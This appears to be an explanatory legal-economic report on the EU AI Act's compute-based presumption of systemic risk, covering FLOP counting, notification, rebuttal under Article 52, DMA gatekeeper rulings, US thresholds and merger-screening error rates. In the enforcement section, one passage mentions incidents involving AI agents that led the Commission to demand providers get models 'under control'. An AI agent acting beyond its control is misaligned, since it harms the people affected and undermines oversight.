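The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only some of them. If a model had 400 billion parameters but used 40 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who entered all 400 billion would get ten times as much and wrongly conclude that the presumption applied.

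### What counts as training compute

The formula covers a single training run, but the threshold applies to cumulative compute. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It doesn't consider a complete list feasible, but it gives these examples:

| Use of compute | Counted? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
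| Training that updates the model's parameters | Yes | Contributes directly to capabilities |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes | The developer had to generate all of it to select the best |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes | Falls under the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Can be hard to distinguish from other public data |
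| Evaluations and simulated attacks | No | They only diagnose the model |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers | No | None given |

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that the 405-billion-parameter model serves as the parent of the 70-billion-parameter one. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that went into training the parent do not count towards the smaller model's total. But if the developer keeps the parent's outputs private, the compute for generating them does count. Generating text takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion tokens from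 the parent would take:

2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The smaller model is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold. Its developer would use up that margin by generating about 4.6 trillion tokens of synthetic data, including any it discarded. If it published the data, none of the compute used to generate it would count. A developer close to the threshold could therefore stay below it by making its synthetic data available to everyone, including competitors.

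The list has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer uses scores for those attempts to adjust the model. The attempts resemble private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them would probably count, but the compute used to train a separate scoring model would not.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so developers cannot lower their total by switching to less precise arithmetic. For the lower criterion of 10^23 FLOP, which helps identify general-purpose models, it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the same model can have two official compute figures.

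Counting rules affect the compute presumption much as market definition affects the merger presumption. In an American merger case, however, the government has to convince a judge that it has defined the market correctly. Under the AI Act, the Commission wrote the counting rules in its guidelines, and providers do the calculation. Because the guidelines aren't binding, a provider could still argue in court that the Act requires a different count.

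### Notice before training starts

The two-week notification period in the European Commission's text of *Article 52* can begin before a model meets the condition for classification, as soon as "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider of a large model will usually know well in advance, because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing resources before they begin.

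The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the cumulative total before they start the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the deadline may pass before the run begins. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at it.

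If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to track the model's compute during training and throughout the model's life. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, even after release, so a series of updates could eventually bring a model above the threshold. This seems to go further than Recital 111, which describes the relevant compute as that used for activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment".

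Companies planning a large merger must also notify the Commission in advance, but EU merger law generally forbids them to complete the deal until the Commission clears it. Article 52 imposes no waiting period, so a provider can notify the Commission and start training the same day.

The Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, which includes supplying it for use in a commercial activity, even for free. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may also cover models they keep in-house and never release to the public.

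### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page reproduces the seven criteria that the Commission must take into account:

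- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

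The annex does not assign weights or minimum scores to these criteria, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. That could matter for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, because an agent may be able to do a lot of damage even if its model took relatively little compute to train.

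The AI Act also presumes, under its criterion on reach, that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This alone does not classify the model as having systemic risk, because reach is only one of the seven criteria. The Digital Markets Act uses the same number of business users, combined with 45 million monthly end users, to presume that an online platform is an important gateway to customers. This suggests, but does not prove, that the drafters of the AI Act borrowed the figure from that law.

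Designation resembles a challenge to a merger below the concentration thresholds, because the authority has to make its case without a presumption. A designated model's provider has to comply with Article 55 only from the day it learns of the decision, while a provider above the threshold has to comply as soon as its model meets the condition.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 has no matching procedure for a model classified through the compute presumption. The provider of such a model presents its arguments with the notification, when the model is new or does not yet exist. But the standard for high-impact capabilities moves, and a model will most likely stop meeting it because other models overtake it later, which is when a review would be most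 useful.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider fails to notify. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may also have to pay a fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and from that day the European Commission could designate models and rule on providers' arguments against classification. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and imposing fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

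Shortly before enforcement began, the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028 but left Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII unchanged. They also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, and promised it "adequate resources". Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. A team of that size has good reason to want a simple numerical rule for deciding which models to examine first.

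The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He founded a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, so he has first-hand knowledge of the process and a commercial interest in it. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, and says the requests show that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

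The Commission took a sharper tone in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Act "is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules. Regnier complained that providers needed to get their "advanced models under control". Such a dispute tests the duties that follow from classification, but it is unlikely to show how the presumption works for a model that may not be among the most advanced.

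### American laws without a rebuttal stage

American lawmakers have put compute thresholds into definitions instead of presumptions. Executive Order 14110 set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set others. A company could not escape the duty to report by showing that its model was harmless or mediocre. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

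California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Like the EU, California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The most demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue condition spares smaller developers some of the burden without a case-by-case procedure, but it measures the developer's resources rather than the danger of a particular model.

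New York's RAISE Act also starts from 10^26 operations. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required the compute to have cost more than $100 million as well. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute had cost more than $5 million. This would have included some models that might stay below the EU's threshold, which does not count the parent model's training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that moved it closer to California's law, with a start date of January 2027.

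The model with 405 billion parameters, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, falls under the EU's presumption but is well below the 10^26 threshold used in the executive order and in California. Its developer would not have had to report it under the order's general threshold, and the model would not bring its developer under California's definition. A threshold ten times higher produces fewer false positives, so a rebuttal stage is less necessary. A developer above the threshold in California can dispute the count, but the law gives it no procedure for showing that its model is less capable than the count implies.

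## What evidence could rebut the compute presumption?

The EU gives providers a procedure for rebutting the presumption, which California's law lacks. Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can submit arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". Under Article 52(3), the European Commission must reject these arguments if the provider has not sufficiently substantiated them and has not demonstrated that the model presents no such risks.

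### What the provider has to show

A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, since systemic risk is by definition specific to those capabilities. The European Commission considers this the appropriate argument for a provider that had to notify because of its model's training compute. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification.

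If the model is finished, the provider should submit its benchmark results, meaning its scores on standard tests. If training is still under way or has not begun, forecasts will do. They can come from a scaling analysis, in which a developer tests several smaller models and extrapolates to the larger one. The Commission also strongly advises providers to send any other information that bears on capability, such as:

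- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the developer selected and processed them
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output
- the tools the model is likely to use
- the expected context length, which is how much text the model can take into account at once

Details about a model can explain why it is weaker than its compute suggests. For example, the Commission notes that models that generate images or video typically have a narrower range of capabilities than those that generate language. The developer of a video model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could therefore have a good case. The case would be stronger if the Commission compared the model with the most advanced general-purpose models of any kind rather than with other video models. Which comparison is correct is unclear from the Act's definition of high-impact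 capabilities.

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risks. This looks much harder. The Act's definition covers risks that arise from a model's reach and risks that arise from foreseeable harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the provider would have to rule out both. The Commission's guidelines include an example of an argument that would not do this, but no example of one that would.

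### Why safety measures do not count

The Commission rules out the argument that the provider has made the model safe, or plans to. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can use its safety measures to comply with Article 55, but not to gain an exemption from it. Otherwise, a provider could gain an exemption by adding a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and would then have no duty under Article 55 to keep the filter working.

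The line between safeguards and evidence of lower capability is less clear for measures that change what a model can do. Removing virology papers from the training data, for example, is a safety measure, but it may also make the model less capable, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on capability. The developer would do better to submit tests showing that the model performs poorly on virology than to describe the removal as a safeguard. Even then, the argument would not help much if the model matched the most capable models at programming.

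American merger law is more lenient on this point, because merging firms can rebut the presumption with a divestiture, as GTCR and Surmodics did in 2025. But a provider can remove a filter far more quickly and easily than firms can undo a completed sale.

### How the Commission decides

The Commission asks whether the provider has presented sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP needs better evidence than one whose model used 1.1 × 10^25. This resembles the sliding scale in *Baker Hughes*.

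Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, it sends the provider a draft of the decision. The provider can respond and can see the Commission's file, except for confidential material. The final decision must give reasons, whether the Commission accepts or rejects the arguments.

Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition for classification, and they continue during the review. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Providers therefore can't use a weak rebuttal to gain time. The drawback is that even a provider with a good rebuttal must carry out the evaluations and risk assessments until the Commission accepts it.

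Acceptance of a rebuttal is also provisional. The provider must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, or as soon as it learns that one will. It must do the same if it discovers that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model under the criteria in Annex XIII at any time.

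### The same test in the Digital Markets Act

The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52. The Commission's test closely follows Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on companies known as gatekeepers. The guidelines' sentence on the burden of adducing evidence also comes almost word for word from that Act's preamble.

A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements, and the law presumes each of them from numbers:

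| Requirement | Numbers that raise the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; the service must also operate in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
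| An entrenched and durable position | User numbers above both of those thresholds in each of the last three years |

A company above the thresholds can present arguments against its designation with its notification, as an AI provider can. The two procedures then differ:

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What can make the case exceptional | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's specific characteristics |
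| Source of the "manifestly" test | The law itself | The Commission's guidelines |
| What follows if the arguments pass | The Commission can open a market investigation or accept them at once | The Commission accepts them |
| Duties during the review | None before designation | All of them |
| Deadline for the first decision | 45 working days | None in Article 52 |

The most important difference is that the Digital Markets Act provides for a market investigation, in which the Commission can spend several more months examining the arguments of a company with a strong but incomplete case. The AI Act has no such stage, so the outcome depends on the "manifestly" test.

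The Commission's choice to follow Article 52 or its own guidelines more closely could help or hurt AI providers. Article 52 requires a provider to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risks, which takes more evidence than calling the presumption into question. If the Commission takes its guidelines literally, a provider could rebut the presumption with evidence that would only have led to an investigation if a platform had submitted it.

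### Which gatekeeper rebuttals succeeded

The AI Act's rebuttal procedure is new, so the Digital Markets Act offers the best evidence of how the Commission applies this kind of test. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (2024) names Gmail, Outlook.com and three other Microsoft services among the successful rebuttals. These are the main cases:

| Service | Outcome | Argument or evidence |
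|---|---|---|
| Gmail (Alphabet), Outlook.com (Microsoft), Samsung's browser | Accepted in 2023 without an investigation | Not important gateways, despite their user numbers |
| iMessage (Apple), Bing and Microsoft's advertising service | Accepted in February 2024 after investigations | Not important gateways, despite their user numbers |
| Edge (Microsoft's browser) | Accepted in February 2024 after an investigation | Few users compared with other browsers; depends on the Blink browser engine; pre-installation on Windows has limited effect |
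| TikTok (ByteDance) | Rejected in 2023 | Low EU turnover; market value mainly from China; no ecosystem of connected services; users also use rival platforms; smaller than Facebook and Instagram; little engagement from advertisers |
| Messenger (Meta) | Rejected in 2023 | Integrated with Facebook, so Facebook's users should not count |

According to *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on the TikTok case, every company whose arguments led to such an investigation avoided designation for the service in question. The Commission opens an investigation only if the company's arguments are already strong, so this doesn't mean that investigations are lenient.

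Edge is the most informative success because a competitor went to court over it. Opera, which makes a rival browser, wanted the Commission to designate Microsoft, but it lost in the EU's General Court in September 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the General Court held that the Commission could rely on Edge's low usage and compare it with that of other browsers. The headline of PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case as court cites 5.8% browser usage* (2026) puts that usage at 5.8%. The General Court also agreed that relying on Blink leaves Microsoft with less control over the browser, and that pre-installation on Windows did not do enough to make Edge an important gateway.

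The Edge ruling is encouraging for AI providers whose models trail the leaders. Edge exceeded the law's absolute thresholds but was small compared with its competitors, and an AI provider can make a similar argument about its model. That argument should carry even more weight under the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models.

Meta argued that the Commission should have excluded people who also used Facebook when counting Messenger's users. The General Court rejected this argument because Messenger has its own apps and people can use it without Facebook, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release from June. The court also found that the Commission did not have to investigate, because Meta's arguments did not manifestly call the presumptions into question.

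In the same judgment, the General Court annulled Meta's designation for Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods. The dispute was about whether Marketplace belonged to a category of service that the law covers, so the annulment was not a successful rebuttal. At the end of July 2023, Meta had limited the number of listings per user, which removed the criterion that the Commission used to identify business users. The Commission designated the service five weeks later using data from the previous three years, without analysing the change. The ruling had little practical effect because the Commission had already taken Marketplace off its list in April 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper*, 2026).

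In its Marketplace ruling, the General Court assessed the Commission's decision against the facts at the time of its adoption, whereas the AI guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If the Commission took eight months to decide and better models appeared in the meantime, the provider could cite the ruling and ask for a comparison with the newer models.

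### The General Court's ruling on TikTok

The General Court of the European Union gave the most detailed judicial account of the "manifestly" test in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, accepted that it met the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the required number. The company argued that the Commission had set too high a standard of proof and dismissed good evidence.

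The General Court held that a company can submit arguments without figures if they relate directly to the presumptions. The law's preamble excludes only economic arguments about market definition or efficiencies. It mentions the number of years above the thresholds as a relevant fact, but the General Court refused to treat this as the only admissible evidence of whether a position is entrenched. If it were, companies could never rebut the presumption of an entrenched position, because that presumption already depends on three years above the thresholds.

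ByteDance argued that mere doubts, or evidence that looked convincing at first sight, should be enough for an investigation. The General Court set a higher standard of proof because the law uses the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". It required arguments that show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question, but said companies do not have to disprove a presumption conclusively.

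ByteDance's evidence fell short of this standard. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, but it met the alternative threshold for market value. The Commission dismissed the turnover figure as irrelevant. The General Court considered this a legal error, because a company might use low turnover, together with other evidence, to show that it has little prospect of making money from its EU users. The error did not change the result, because ByteDance's other arguments failed and its turnover and user numbers were growing fast.

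One of ByteDance's arguments was that most of its market value came from China. The General Court replied that the company could spend that wealth in Europe. If cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, ByteDance had to prove it, and it had not.

ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because the company lacked an ecosystem like Meta's. The General Court accepted that an ecosystem can be relevant but held that a service can be an important gateway without one. The Commission had pointed out that TikTok was already half the size of Facebook and Instagram.

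The General Court found it unsurprising that many TikTok users also used those two platforms, since both had been popular in Europe before TikTok arrived. It concluded that ByteDance's arguments were insufficient, individually or together. Wolters Kluwer's post criticises this conclusion because it leaves companies with little idea of what evidence would have been enough.

### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case on 12 May 2026 as a Grand Chamber, the large panel it uses for important cases. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) described the appeal as the first challenge to a gatekeeper designation to reach that court.

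ByteDance mainly argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests, which the General Court had merged. In its view, a company must show that its case is exceptional to avoid designation immediately, but should need to show less to get an investigation. Crofts (2026), in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, reported the company's position that it only had to "call into question" its status, not prove it wrong. ByteDance also argued that the Commission must open an investigation when a company passes the lower test, even though the law says that it "may".

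The Commission replied that there is only one test. It said that the burden of proof stays with the company, even during an investigation, and that the Commission has discretion over whether to open one. It had not needed investigations when the company was clearly right.

According to Wolters Kluwer's post, ByteDance's reading is reasonable because a company that gets only one chance to submit evidence can't know how much it will need. But the choice between the two readings probably doesn't matter much in practice, according to the post, since "manifestly" already requires very clear evidence.

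ByteDance also argued that TikTok itself had only 8–12% of its market and that businesses could reach the same people through other social networks, several of which had copied its short videos. The Commission answered that people who use several platforms can still be hard for businesses to reach elsewhere, and that users spend much more time on TikTok than on its rivals. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance complained that a law meant for entrenched companies was catching fast-growing challengers. The Commission saw TikTok's rapid growth as a reason to act early.

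ByteDance's remaining complaint was about its right to be heard. It had notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and received a letter with its preliminary views on 26 July. The final decision in September contained new points, including that ByteDance did have an ecosystem. The General Court had acknowledged that ByteDance received no warning of this point but considered the Commission's other reasons sufficient. The Commission told the Court of Justice that a letter written so early could not have contained its full assessment.

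On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. His opinion is not binding and covers only the parts of the case that the court asked him to address. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard, which Biondi explained as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". But Biondi agreed with ByteDance that the Commission must investigate if a company meets this standard.

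Schrepel, who has questioned the legality of the Digital Markets Act, objects that the standard has no basis in competition law. He searched 1,061 EU judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the General Court's ruling on TikTok. He also notes that competition authorities normally have to prove that a company is dominant, and that companies can submit new evidence in court. The appeal was still pending when he wrote on 19 October, and no later judgment can be confirmed.

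A judgment would not directly bind the Commission in its decisions on AI models, because Article 52 is in a different law and lacks the word "manifestly". But the Commission borrowed the test, so the judgment would be the obvious guide to the test's meaning.

Biondi's view on timing could cause more trouble for AI providers than his standard of proof. He thinks companies must submit all their rebuttal evidence with the notification. Platforms already know their user numbers by then, but an AI provider often has to notify before training begins. If the court agreed with him and the same rule applied under the AI Act, a provider might have to rely on forecasts even if it had real benchmark results by the time the Commission decided. The provider might be able to add those results when responding to a draft rejection, but the guidelines don't settle this.

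### A hypothetical rebuttal at 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company plans a language model with 200 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is twice the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission before it starts the main training run. It believes that its training methods are behind those of the leading developers and wants to rebut the presumption. It has already trained three smaller models with the same methods and given them a difficult benchmark:

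| Training compute (FLOP) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 | 80% |
| 2 × 10^23 | 56% |
| 2 × 10^24 | 39% |
| 2 × 10^25 (forecast) | 27% |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduced errors by 30%, so the company forecasts an error rate of 0.7 × 39% ≈ 27% for the new model. Suppose the five best models on the market get 8% to 12% of answers wrong. The new model would then make more than twice as many errors as any of them.

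An error in the compute estimate would hardly affect this conclusion. If the company used 30% more compute than planned, the same trend would predict about 26% wrong answers instead of 27%.

The Commission could easily find weaknesses in the forecast, however. Capabilities sometimes jump, as GPT-3's arithmetic did, instead of following a smooth trend. The trend also leaves out gains from methods the company did not use on the smaller models, such as additional reinforcement learning or access to tools. A single benchmark is also weak evidence about a general-purpose model, which might be mediocre at mathematics but among the best at finding software vulnerabilities.

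A better submission would forecast results on many benchmarks, including tests of dangerous capabilities, and give a range for each. It would show how the model is expected to perform after all planned training and with the tools it will have. The company should also test competing models under the same conditions and avoid benchmarks on which nearly every recent model gets full marks, since these would hide differences between models.

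Even this might not be enough, because neither the Act nor the guidelines say how far behind a model has to be. The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced "models", so a model can qualify without being the best. The gatekeeper cases suggest that a clear gap matters more than not being the leader. Edge had a small fraction of browser use and was not designated, while TikTok was designated despite being half the size of Facebook and Instagram. A model with more than twice the error rate of its competitors on most benchmarks would have a reasonable case, but one only a few points behind would probably fail.

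The model would pass 10^25 FLOP about halfway through training, after roughly 8.3 trillion tokens. If the Commission had not decided by then, the company would have to comply with the duties for models with systemic risk while it waited.

Suppose the Commission accepts the rebuttal, and the finished model gets 27% of the answers wrong, as forecast. A year later, the company plans further training that should reduce this to 13%. It would have to notify the Commission again as soon as it knew the change was coming. If its competitors improved instead, the company would not have to do anything, and its case for staying exempt would strengthen.

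### Real rebuttals under the AI Act

No rebuttal under Article 52, accepted or rejected, can be confirmed from Commission or provider sources. The Commission's guidelines date from July 2025, before the procedure took effect, so they could not include any decided cases. Some providers may have attempted a rebuttal since then without it becoming public, because Article 52 does not require them or the Commission to announce it.

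## How often do concentration screens get mergers wrong?

The compute presumption has no public record of contested cases, but economists can check the merger presumption using merger retrospectives, which measure how prices or quality changed after a completed merger while controlling for other influences.

These error rates are easy to misread because they depend on which mergers are in the denominator. Suppose a presumption covers 20 mergers, 5 of which are harmless. Those 5 false positives are 25% of the presumed mergers, but if there are 100 harmless mergers in total, they are only 5% of the harmless ones.

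### Kwoka's collection of retrospectives

The best-known error rate comes from John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, who published it in the *Antitrust Law Journal* in 2017 and summarised it in *Reviving Merger Control* (2018). Kwoka compiled the existing retrospectives, sorted the mergers by concentration and tested how a presumption based on the US agencies' thresholds at the time would have performed. Those thresholds were an HHI above 2,500 and an increase of at least 200. Prices went up in 86% of the mergers that met both conditions, so at most 14% were false positives.

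He also looked at mergers below an HHI of 1,500, which the agencies treated as a safe harbour, and found "a considerable number" of harmful ones. His summary gives no percentage for them, so the table of his results has a gap:

| | Prices rose | Prices did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **HHI above 2,500 and rise of at least 200** | 86% | 14% |
| **HHI below 1,500** | "A considerable number" | No figure |

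The presumption did even better when Kwoka replaced the HHI with the number of significant competitors left after the merger. Kwoka, in *Structural presumption in U.S. merger control policy would strengthen modern antitrust enforcement*, a blog post from December 2018, gives these results for about 40 mergers:

| Significant competitors left | Mergers that raised prices |
|---|---|
| Five or fewer | 100% |
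| Six | 80% |
| Seven | 50% |

For all mergers that left six or fewer competitors, the error rate was 5.3%. That would fit one harmless merger out of 19, with 14 of the 19 leaving five or fewer competitors. If so, the absence of errors in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if 15% of mergers leaving five or fewer competitors were harmless, a sample of 14 would contain no harmless ones about one time in ten.

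The 86% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the mergers in the sample raised prices. If most did, picking mergers at random would also have produced a good record. This is a real possibility, because Kwoka's 2014 book on published retrospectives reported an average price increase of about 7%.

Kwoka wants a stronger presumption, and he thinks false negatives are the bigger problem. Of the mergers it investigated that left more than four significant competitors, the FTC acted against 36.2% in 1996–2003, 15.6% in 2004–2007 and none in 2008–2011. In his data, every merger that left five competitors raised prices.

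### Hospital mergers

The HHI doesn't reflect how closely two firms compete. A merger of two hospitals that each have 15% of a city's patients adds 450 points to the HHI, whether they are next door to each other or an hour apart. A diversion ratio captures the difference by measuring the share of one hospital's patients who would go to the other if their first choice were unavailable.

Garmon (2017), in *The accuracy of hospital merger screening methods*, applied several screening methods to pre-merger data from 28 hospital mergers and compared the predictions with the actual price changes, measured against control hospitals. Diversion ratios were more accurate than the HHI and other traditional measures. So were two measures based on models of how patients choose hospitals, one of which estimates how much patients value access to a hospital.

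This ranking shows that, at least for hospitals, an authority with data on patients' choices can do better than one with only market shares. It does not measure how many harmful hospital mergers an HHI threshold would miss. In a shorter article, *Hospital Mergers* (2017), Garmon compares merger prediction to hurricane forecasting. Since about 2000, the average error of a two-day forecast of a hurricane's path has fallen from 130 nautical miles to 60, partly because forecasters check their models against past storms.

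A larger study, *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023), examined 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016 and estimated an average price increase of roughly 5%. Prices rose more than average after mergers that the authorities had selected for detailed investigation but that still went ahead, so the authorities were looking at the right mergers.

### Packaged goods

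The most systematic test is *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023; revised August 2025; published in the *American Economic Review*, 2026), which covers food, drink, cosmetics and other goods sold in American shops. It studies every deal worth more than $280 million between 2006 and 2017 in which both companies sold the same kind of product in the same area. The sample contains 47 deals, or 129 mergers when each affected product market is counted separately.

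For each merger, the study used prices from the previous three years to estimate a trend for every brand, adjusting for the season, local incomes and ingredient costs. It then extended the trend for two years after the merger and treated any difference between actual prices and the trend as the merger's effect.

Prices rose by 0.3% on average, but they fell by more than 2.1% in a quarter of the mergers and rose by more than 3.7% in another quarter. About half the mergers raised prices, so a screen that flagged mergers at random would be right about half the time.

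Concentration explained little of this variation. For every 100 points a merger added to the HHI, prices rose by about 0.2 percentage points more at the merging firms and 0.3 more at their competitors. Where the level of the HHI was higher, price increases at the merging firms were slightly smaller, perhaps because mergers in concentrated markets go ahead only if they look harmless. Even when the economists combined the HHI, its rise, the merging firms' share and other market data in complicated ways, they explained less than 10% of the differences between mergers. Extreme values were more useful, since mergers that added more than about 175 points, or gave the merged firm more than about 20% of the market, were more likely than not to raise the merging firms' prices.

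Bhattacharya and colleagues also estimated how much the agencies learn by investigating. In their model, an agency starts with a forecast based on market structure, updates it with what the investigation finds, and challenges the merger if the expected price increase is too large. An agency with only the structural forecast would correctly predict whether prices would go up or down for 56% of mergers, compared with 83% after investigating. The 83% figure is less certain, with a standard error of 9 percentage points.

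The model suggests that US agencies challenge packaged-goods mergers when they expect prices to rise by more than about 5% or 6%. The economists then simulated an agency that challenges every merger it expects to raise prices at all. Converted into numbers per 100 mergers, their estimates come to roughly this:

| | Prices would rise | Prices would not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Current policy: challenged** | 7 | Close to 0 |
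| **Current policy: allowed** | 46 | 46 |
| **Strictest policy: challenged** | 51 | 6 |
| **Strictest policy: allowed** | 7 | 36 |

These are the errors of full investigations, so a presumption that firms could not rebut would do worse. Under current policy, nearly all the errors are false negatives. The strictest policy would prevent most of them and block few harmless mergers, but the agencies would have to bring more than seven times as many challenges. The agencies would also miss more harmful mergers than the table shows if their investigations are less informative, as the economists found when they repeated the analysis with household panel data.

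### The level of the HHI or its change

The US presumption normally requires both a high HHI and a significant increase in HHI. Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, argue that authorities should look only at the increase when screening for price rises caused by lost competition between the merging firms.

A textbook model in which firms choose how much to produce shows why. In this model, a firm's profit margin depends on its market share:

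(P − c) / P = s / ε

Here P is the price, c is the cost of producing one more unit, s is the firm's share as a fraction, and ε is the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1%.

Suppose two firms each have 10% of the market, the price is $100 and ε = 1.5. Each firm has a margin of 100 × 0.10 / 1.5 = $6.67, so its unit cost is $93.33. With 20% of the market, the merged firm would set a margin of $13.33 at the same price. It will therefore keep the price at $100 only if its unit cost falls by 7.1%, to $86.67.

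This calculation does not use the competitors' shares. If four firms share the rest of the market as in the earlier six-firm example, the HHI after the merger is 2,050. If a single competitor has the other 80%, the HHI is 6,800. The merger adds 200 points in both cases, and the merged firm needs the same saving to keep prices down. For two equal firms whose merger adds 100 points, the required saving is about 5%.

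Nocke and Whinston concluded that the US thresholds of the time were probably too lax unless mergers reduce costs by at least 5%. Savings that large seem unusual. Kwoka cites a review of merger retrospectives that found average savings of less than 1%, and a study of hospitals that found about 1.5%. Some industries may do better. A study of American power plants found that mergers typically made them more efficient.

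The data on packaged goods mostly support Nocke and Whinston. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared the effects of the same merger in different parts of the country. Prices rose more where the merger added more than 200 points to the HHI, but the level of the HHI made no consistent difference. But this pattern did not appear in the household data.

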